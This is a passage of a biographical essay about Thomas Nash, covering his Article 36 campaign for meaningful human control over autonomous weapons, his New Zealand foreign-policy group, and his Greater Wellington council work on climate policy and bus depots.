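Suppose a crew sends the ministry's aircraft to search a district for rocket launchers mounted on lorries. After an hour it finds a match. The operator needs to know why the software picked this lorry, who is near it, what destroying it would achieve, and whether an explosion would wreck the nearby houses or the water main. The operator must then order the strike. A system that fires unless somebody presses "cancel" within thirty seconds would fail this test, because it can strike without any positive action by the operator. If the lorry was actually carrying drainpipes, the operator and the planners have to answer for the mistake and cannot simply blame the software.

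Twenty minutes later the aircraft finds a second matching lorry, beside a market. What the operator learned about the first lorry doesn't settle whether hitting this one is lawful, so the operator has to go through the same steps again. Article 36 therefore applied its requirements to each individual attack. If a single order at take-off could authorise every strike of the day, no one would have assessed the strike beside the market. Article 36 did accept that one attack may include several objects, such as a row of launchers parked together.

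Nash put the legal side of this argument to governments in April 2015, in one of the statements collected in Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015). An attack must be limited in time and space, he said, so that a commander can gather the information needed to judge it. The user has less control as the weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area or relies on broader indicators of what counts as a target. Control also weakens in places where many people and objects match those indicators.

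### Nash's part in the argument

Article 36 credits Moyes, not Nash, with promoting "meaningful human control" as an organising term, and Moyes gave the expert presentation on it at the 2016 UN meeting. Article 36 published the 2013 paper under its own name, so Nash's share in writing it is unknown. As director, he presented the idea to journalists and diplomats. In the press release for the launch, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), Nash called on the UK government to require meaningful human control over every attack, while Moyes pointed out the gap between the ministers' position and the doctrine.

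Nash spoke under his own name at the first UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, held within the CCW in May 2014. In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, he argued that it was not enough to ask whether a machine could comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, because those rules rest on principles of humanity that require human beings to reason morally about each attack. He wanted a new treaty to make that requirement explicit.

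He told UNA-UK afterwards that the meeting "went very well" and meaningful human control had come up many times in the debate and in the chair's report. He correctly expected governments to continue the discussion in 2015. He also thought NGO coalitions would deliver bans on nuclear weapons and killer robots. Governments adopted the nuclear treaty three years later, but there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons.

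His most distinctive contribution is an article in a human rights journal, *The Technologies of Violence and Global Inequality* (2015). Rich countries make most of the weapons and dominate the meetings about controlling them, while armed violence mostly affects poorer countries. Nash expected autonomous weapons to widen that gap. He cited Article 36's research on nuclear disarmament talks, which found that on average only 1% of the lowest-income parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty spoke in the specialised sessions between 2010 and 2014. The figures support his point about the meetings, but his forecast about the weapons is less secure because he did not consider whether cheap autonomous drones might help a weaker army against a stronger one.

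Nash criticised consensus-based forums in 2012 but later encouraged governments to address autonomous weapons in one. In the *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016), which he delivered for Article 36, he welcomed the participation of all the most advanced weapons producers. He asked governments to set up a formal group of government experts to work towards a binding treaty. They agreed to set up the group that December but did not instruct it to negotiate a treaty.

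### Nash's appeal to New Zealand

New Zealand stayed out of the argument at first. Its officials said in 2015 that they were in "listening mode", and the foreign minister, Murray McCully, said the technology did not exist yet. That August Nash spoke at a forum in Wellington convened by Peace Movement Aotearoa, the coordinator of the national campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New Zealand experts weigh in* (2015) names him as a speaker but does not record his remarks.

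In a radio interview from the same visit, he said other states would listen if New Zealand pushed for wider disarmament, according to RNZ's *Campaigner calls on NZ to lead weapons ban* (2015). Article 36's *'Virtually no public scrutiny'* (2015) adds that he urged governments to start negotiating a prohibition. At that point, sophisticated artificial intelligence worried him less than the next generation of drones, which armies might send out to find and fire on targets without human involvement.

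In April 2018, after leaving Article 36, Nash made the case again in *The truly killer app literally kills*, published on the New Zealand news site The Spinoff (Nash, 2018). He asked the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the disarmament minister, Winston Peters, to join the countries calling for a prohibition and help them achieve it. To people who thought the effort hopeless, he replied that "we should give it a crack". He thought New Zealand had more influence than its size suggests, and recalled seeing diplomats "fist bump" after winning its vote at the United Nations.

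He compared the arrival of robots and artificial intelligence in war to the inventions of gunpowder and nuclear weapons. Armed drones still had human pilots, he wrote, but the technology for handing the pilots' decisions to machines was not far away. He cited two experimental combat jets, the British Taranis and the American X-47B, and a US research project on swarms of drones that would carry out every step of a strike. He believed there was little time left to stop such weapons.

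Neither jet entered service, but Nash was broadly right about the direction of weapons development, and his 2015 remark about next-generation drones has held up better than his choice of jets. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as now reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. In a joint statement reported in PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross committee said that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway". The change has been slower than Nash's most alarming passages implied. According to activists in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), some forces have already deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently, but only in a few cases.

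The 2018 article also contains most of what Nash has said publicly about artificial intelligence beyond weapons. He recommended a documentary, *Do You Trust This Computer?*, as "compelling viewing on the risks of pursuing digital super-intelligence", but complained that nearly everyone in it was an educated white man. He mentioned public concern about political manipulation on social media and algorithms that profile immigrants. He wrote that New Zealand should make the most of the technology "so that it benefits humanity rather than ushering in our demise". He did not say how likely he thought that demise was or propose any rules for civilian systems.

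Article 36 went further in a 2024 submission to the UN, which suggests that governments could regulate artificial intelligence by limiting its use in particular roles instead of regulating the technology directly. Nash had left the organisation years earlier, so the submission is not evidence of his opinion.

### Two objections

The British government opposed a ban on the grounds that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, as Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told Parliament in March 2013. Article 36 replied that Britain should want a treaty whichever way it read the law. If the law already ruled out fully autonomous attacks, a treaty would state this clearly and would not require Britain to give anything up, since it had promised not to make such weapons. If the law allowed such attacks, as the doctrine note suggested, it did not protect the human control that ministers had promised.

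This is a good reply to a government that had made that promise, but it is weaker against Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught at the US Naval War College and expected the United States to need the weapons. They pointed out that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, and that future combat may move too fast for people to follow. In their view, existing law would already forbid some autonomous weapons and severely limit others, so lawyers should judge how armies used the rest. They called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. A ban might also rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones.

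The claim that a ban is premature is now out of date. At the 2015 meeting, Nash also warned against waiting. In Article 36's experience, governments that already owned a weapon tended to argue that it must be legal because no one had prohibited it.

The argument that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians is harder to answer. In Article 36's *Interview on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, which first appeared in the magazine *Dazed and Confused*, Nash discussed the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had proposed an "ethical governor" to keep a weapon's behaviour within the law. Nash called this a "dream of the perfect, friendly killer robot". He argued more seriously that only a moral agent should decide to kill. The laws of war have force, he said, because people choose every day not to kill a civilian or torture a prisoner, and a machine that follows its program makes no such choice.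 This argument would apply however much the software improved. But it will not persuade someone who judges weapons mainly by how many civilians they kill, and Nash did not say what he would do if the machine were safer.

The other common objection is that "meaningful human control" is too vague to put into law. Article 36 replied in its 2015 statements, which Laura Boillot delivered, that no government had defended weapons without human control, or with control "devoid of meaning". It argued that governments that found the phrase unclear should therefore help define it, starting with how they controlled the weapons they already had. In 2016, some delegates said that autonomous weapons were too hard to define. Nash similarly replied that, since many of them agreed that weapons should stay under human control, they could begin by working out how much control was necessary.

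This was a sensible plan for negotiations, because a loose phrase let governments with different interests start talking, but it was weaker as an argument for a ban. Nash defined lethal autonomous weapons in his 2015 article as those that work "without meaningful human control", and in 2016 he argued that accepting the need for control "necessarily leads to a prohibition" of them. The conclusion follows automatically from that definition, but governments still have to decide which weapons it covers.

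Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) proposes a ban on systems that target people directly. Users of other systems would have to understand what triggers an attack, assess where they mean to use the weapon, and limit how long it operates and over how wide an area. The treaty would also ban any system that cannot meet those conditions. Missile defences could remain legal, because they target weapons and their operators can control where and when they work. Words such as "sufficiently" still leave room for dispute, but a military lawyer could apply these tests to a real weapon more easily than the 2013 formula.

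### New Zealand's policy and the Geneva talks

Three and a half years after Nash's article, New Zealand adopted the position he had asked for. A Cabinet committee considered *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) on 16 November 2021, and the government then announced that it would seek new international law to prohibit some autonomous weapons and limit others. It also promised to play a leading role in building a coalition for this. In a survey of 2,000 people for the policy review, 72% had opposed autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch credits Phil Twyford, then the disarmament minister, and eight years of pressure from the national campaign's 11 NGOs. There is no evidence that Nash's article changed the government's position.

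A New Zealand diplomat told the experts in Geneva that the policy had survived a change of government, according to MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. New Zealand also endorsed an American-led voluntary declaration on military artificial intelligence in 2024. MFAT's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes such declarations as interim steps towards binding rules.

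The Geneva experts finished a three-year round of work on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that governments had weakened the final report, but a record number supported negotiations on binding rules. Before the CCW's review conference that November, New Zealand joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in proposing to open such negotiations. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

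On 21 November the conference agreed that experts should start drawing up rules and finish within two years. The News International reported that the conference left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

In 2024, Article 36 argued for moving the negotiations to a forum where no single country could stop them. The new talks remain inside the CCW, so any of its 128 parties can still block the text in 2028.

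## Politics and local government in New Zealand

Nash stood for Parliament in the September 2017 general election, eleven weeks after governments adopted the nuclear ban treaty. He was the Green Party's candidate in Palmerston North, his home town, and came fourth of five with 1,960 votes, about 6% of the total, according to the Electoral Commission's *Palmerston North*. Iain Lees-Galloway held the seat for Labour with 18,338. New Zealanders also cast a separate vote for a party, and the Greens received 2,166 party votes there. Small parties win most of their seats through the party vote, so a Green candidate in a Labour town had little prospect of entering Parliament.

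Nash told Victoria University of Wellington that he "became more radicalised on climate change" after coming home. Iona Pannett, a Green city councillor in Wellington, and others had shown him how many decisions affecting emissions are made by local and regional government. He took a university post and helped start a foreign policy group before first standing for a council in 2019.

Massey University's humanities and social sciences college made Nash its first social entrepreneur-in-residence from 1 June 2018. A social enterprise is a business that puts social aims ahead of profit. Nash's campaigns had all been non-profit, and he openly doubted the idea of social enterprise, asking whether it was "just a market-based alternative to people-power, democracy and responsible government". His duties included guest lectures in three core arts courses and an adjunct lectureship in politics. He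 told the NZ Herald that he also wanted to connect students with outside organisations, giving the example of a group trying to make Massey plastic-free. The appointment was for one year, but Victoria University's profile of him still listed the title after he was elected to the council in October 2019.

### The case for an independent foreign policy

Nash founded New Zealand Alternative in May 2018 with Max Harris, Nina Hall and Laura O'Connell Rapira. New Zealand's leaders often say they pursue an "independent foreign policy", meaning that they decide the country's positions for themselves. In *Why it's time to push NZ foreign policy thinking*, Nash (2018) complained that hardly anyone tested this claim, that a small group of people dominated the discussion, and that trade, alliances and intelligence seldom came up for public debate. He admired the country's nuclear-free policy and its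 opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He thought independence required a government to take risks and take the initiative, as he had urged ministers to do on autonomous weapons that April.

The group's first report, *Aotearoa New Zealand and Conflict Prevention* (Harris, Nash and colleagues, 2018), was published on 24 October 2018. It proposed that the government set up a permanent Conflict Prevention Unit to support peace talks abroad. The report lists four authors but not their individual contributions. It drew on more than 30 interviews, including one with Jonas Gahr Støre, who had launched the Oslo Process as Norway's foreign minister.

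Their precedent was Bougainville, a part of Papua New Guinea where armed groups had been fighting the government. In 1997 New Zealand hosted two rounds of talks at an army camp near Christchurch and left the terms to the parties, who reached a truce. No later New Zealand government had put comparable effort into mediation. The proposed unit would train mediators, watch for conflicts where New Zealand might be useful, offer a place for talks, and record what New Zealanders had learned in conflict zones.

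Harris and colleagues compared eight options, from a feasibility study to a Peace Commission with its own minister. An important question was whether the unit should sit inside the foreign ministry. Officials there would have a minister's attention, but the parties to a conflict might associate them with Five Eyes, the intelligence network of New Zealand, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Harris and colleagues therefore chose a publicly funded body outside the ministry, and accepted that it might have less influence with ministers. It would have six staff and cost NZ$1.1 million a year, including NZ$720,000 for staff. That budget excluded the cost of hosting foreign delegations, which other agencies would have to pay.

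Several of the people they interviewed saw difficulties. Offering to mediate between Indonesia and West Papua, for example, could harm trade with Indonesia. Parliament's three-year term gives politicians little reason to fund work that takes a decade to show results. The authors answered the complaint that the money was needed for child poverty and housing at home by saying that New Zealand is a fairly rich country and that preventing a war costs less than keeping the peace after one. Bethan Greener, a politics scholar at Massey, asked whether New Zealand was any good at mediation. This was the hardest question for them, because their main evidence was a single case from two decades earlier in which they admitted the country's role had been "in some ways minimal". They answered that Norway and Switzerland had also had to build up their skills over time.

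The foreign minister, Winston Peters, had invited bold ideas that June. He responded to this idea by saying that New Zealand was already doing good work and that he would need more money from the finance minister to do more. Nash thought the sum was a worthwhile investment that all parties could support.

No government has set up the unit. In *Peace Mediation and Conflict Resolution* (2024), a reply to a journalist, officials at the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade wrote that they had no plans for a dedicated mediation capability because the work was already part of what all their staff did. But they had given about NZ$4 million, more than three years of the proposed unit's budget, to Conciliation Resources, an international peacebuilding NGO. The Listener reports that an official advisory group also recommended more peace diplomacy in 2023. Its chair, Colin Keating, was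 interviewed for the 2018 report, so the two recommendations are not fully independent.

### Two council elections

The Greater Wellington Regional Council was unpopular when Nash stood for election to it in 2019. It had recently redesigned the city's bus network, and RNZ's *Chris Laidlaw rules himself out of council elections* (2019) reports that a departing councillor said the network still had problems. Nash said more bluntly in the Green Party's *Green team line up announced for Wellington elections* (2019) that the council had "let people down" and needed to give them a reason to trust it. He promised to fix the buses, complete the rail network through the city, restore waterways, create a "blue belt" along the coast and put the climate first in council decisions. Sue Kedgley, the sitting Green councillor, was stepping down after two terms.

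Greater Wellington Regional Council uses the single transferable vote. Voters rank the candidates, and anyone who reaches a quota wins a seat. A winner's surplus votes and the votes of eliminated candidates pass to the voters' next choices. In October 2019, 23 people stood for the five seats in the Wellington constituency. Nash received 9,173 first preferences against a quota of about 8,650, according to the council's *Wellington Constituency Final Result Report 2019* (2022). He was the only candidate to win on the first count, more than 3,000 votes ahead of the next candidate.

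He kept his seat in October 2022 with 9,396 first preferences, the third-highest total, and passed the quota on the sixth count. Greater Wellington Regional Council's *Declaration of Result* (2022) shows a larger turnout, so his share of first preferences fell from about 18% to 15%. The Greens ran a second candidate this time, Yadana Saw, who finished just ahead of him, and together they took 30%.

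### What a regional council can do about the climate

Greater Wellington, one of New Zealand's regional councils, manages its region's air, water, soil and coastline, controls pests, prepares for natural disasters and is involved in regional transport, according to Policy.nz's *Greater Wellington Regional Council*. It also looks after flood protection and regional parks. The council plans and helps to fund the region's Metlink buses and trains, and private companies operate the buses under contract.

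Nash thought this list included some of the most effective ways to cut emissions in the country. He chaired the council's new Climate Committee in his first term, and in 2021 he made the argument in a statement on Scoop about the national Climate Change Commission's draft advice. The region's road transport emissions had risen by 8% since 2001. To reverse that, he wanted councils to give more road space to buses, cyclists and pedestrians, and he wanted public housing built around stations and along transport routes, so that fewer people needed to drive. The council was adding 98 electric buses, which would make one in five Metlink buses electric. He asked the national government to buy electric buses in bulk for the whole country, which he expected to be the cheapest way to replace diesel buses.

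He also thought the commission should give electric buses more prominence relative to electric cars. He said that, "dollar for dollar", public transport would do far more for the country's climate targets, although he gave no costings. The council was phasing out livestock grazing on its own land and restoring wetlands and native forest, which store carbon and reduce flooding. Nash chaired the committee and spoke for it in public, but the full council of 13 members made these decisions, and he had one vote.

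In a column for The Spinoff, Nash called for a ban on fossil fuels, a measure well beyond a regional council's powers. He used the examples of nuclear weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, to argue that a ban is the first step towards getting rid of a threat. The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, because most of the countries that voted for the nuclear treaty had no such weapons to give up, while every country burns fossil fuels.

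### Bringing the bus depots under public control

After the 2022 election, Nash became chair of the Transport Committee. The committee's most lasting project under him may be a plan to buy land for parking buses.

When the plan began, private companies owned the depots, buses and charging equipment, and supplied them under their contracts to run services. In Greater Wellington Regional Council's *Communities to have their say on bringing bus infrastructure back* (2023), Nash said that this made long-term investment difficult, because several companies owned the depots and their contracts ran for fixed terms. An electric bus depot needs chargers and a heavy-duty power connection. A company whose contract may end in a few years has little reason to pay for equipment that will last much longer. If the council pays instead, it may lose the use of the equipment when another company takes over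 the contract.

Private ownership of depots also affects who can bid. A company that already has a depot in Wellington can offer to run a route from it, while a newcomer must first find a large, flat site in a hilly city. The council might then receive few bids and pay more than it should. If it owned the depot, it could let whichever company won the contract use it.

Councillors agreed on 24 August 2023 to consult the public, but they were not proposing to employ the drivers. Samantha Gain, Metlink's manager, said that the council wanted more control of depots in the short to medium term but did not want to run daily operations. The council had already secured land at Lyall Bay, near the airport. The national government's draft transport policy, published a week before the councillors' decision, also encouraged the council. It indicated 50% more money for public transport services and 46%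 more for infrastructure over three years. Labour lost power at the election that October, so the council could not rely on those figures.

The consultation was part of the council's ten-year plan for 2024 to 2034, and 86% of respondents approved the depot strategy. Respondents chose to take part and may care more about buses than their neighbours do, so the figure is not a reliable measure of support across the region.

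In June 2025 Greater Wellington Regional Council announced that it had bought a one-hectare site for a bus depot in Happy Valley, in the south of the city. Its announcement, *Happy Valley land purchased for Metlink bus depot* (2025), does not give the price. The site is near the start of several routes, including the frequent route 1. The council needed more space because the old Kilbirnie depot is prone to earthquake damage and has an uncertain future after 2030, while the Rongotai depot is cramped. It was also starting work on a depot by the airport and looking for another site north of Wellington.

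Nash defended the purchase mainly as a way to increase competition. He said that companies without depots could now bid for Metlink contracts, and that "open and fair competition" would bring value for money. He also said that the purchase would give the council the certainty to invest in chargers. The competition argument was fairly conservative for a Green councillor, since he wanted public ownership of the land partly so that private firms would compete harder to use it. It is plausible, but nobody can test it until companies bid for contracts that include the new depots.

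The climate benefit will take time too. The council was due to take possession in May 2026 and planned to open the depot in mid-2028. It will hold up to 80 diesel buses until the site has enough power and chargers for electric ones.

### Rates, rail and Nash's departure

By 2025 the council's critics were talking about money as well as buses. Councils in New Zealand raise much of their income through rates, a tax on property. In Greater Wellington Regional Council's *Grenville GASKELL*, a candidate statement for that year's election, Gaskell called recent and forecast rates increases unaffordable for many households and businesses. Nigel Elder stood for ACT Local, the local government arm of a party that favours lower taxes. In Greater Wellington Regional Council's *Nigel ELDER*, he complained of "more bureaucracy and red tape" and of political grandstanding.

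Both men were campaigning against the whole council in other constituencies, and Nash is not known to have replied to either. The closest he came to an answer was his argument that spending on land and chargers for the depots now should make contracts cheaper later. He did not estimate the savings, and the argument might not reassure a household facing a higher bill this year.

Nash's 2019 promises were only partly met. More electric buses arrived and the council began to secure its depots, but Wellington did not get its railway through the city. In August 2023, nearly four years after his election, Nash was still talking about preparing for mass transit "in the future". He had said in 2021 that regional government needed the right support from central government, and a new railway costs far more than a regional council can pay alone. That is a fair excuse, but the council faced the same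 limit when he made the promise.

Nash did not stand again. The Post reported his decision on 2 April 2025, according to Sizzltek Wiki's *2025 Greater Wellington Regional Council election*. Wellington Regional Council's *Further Notice of Election and Poll and Declaration of Elected Candidates* (2025) does not list him among the Wellington candidates. Neither document gives his reason. He decided months before nominations closed, so the campaign statements about rates cannot explain his decision.

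His term ended with the October 2025 election, in which the Greens fell from three seats to two and ACT Local won one. Ros Connelly, a councillor from Upper Hutt, now chairs the Public Transport Committee, according to Greater Wellington Regional Council's *New leadership for Greater Wellington committees facing ‘brave new world’* (2025). Council chair Daran Ponter said then that buses and trains would keep running whatever form local government took after the reforms he expected. Nash's activities since leaving office are unclear.
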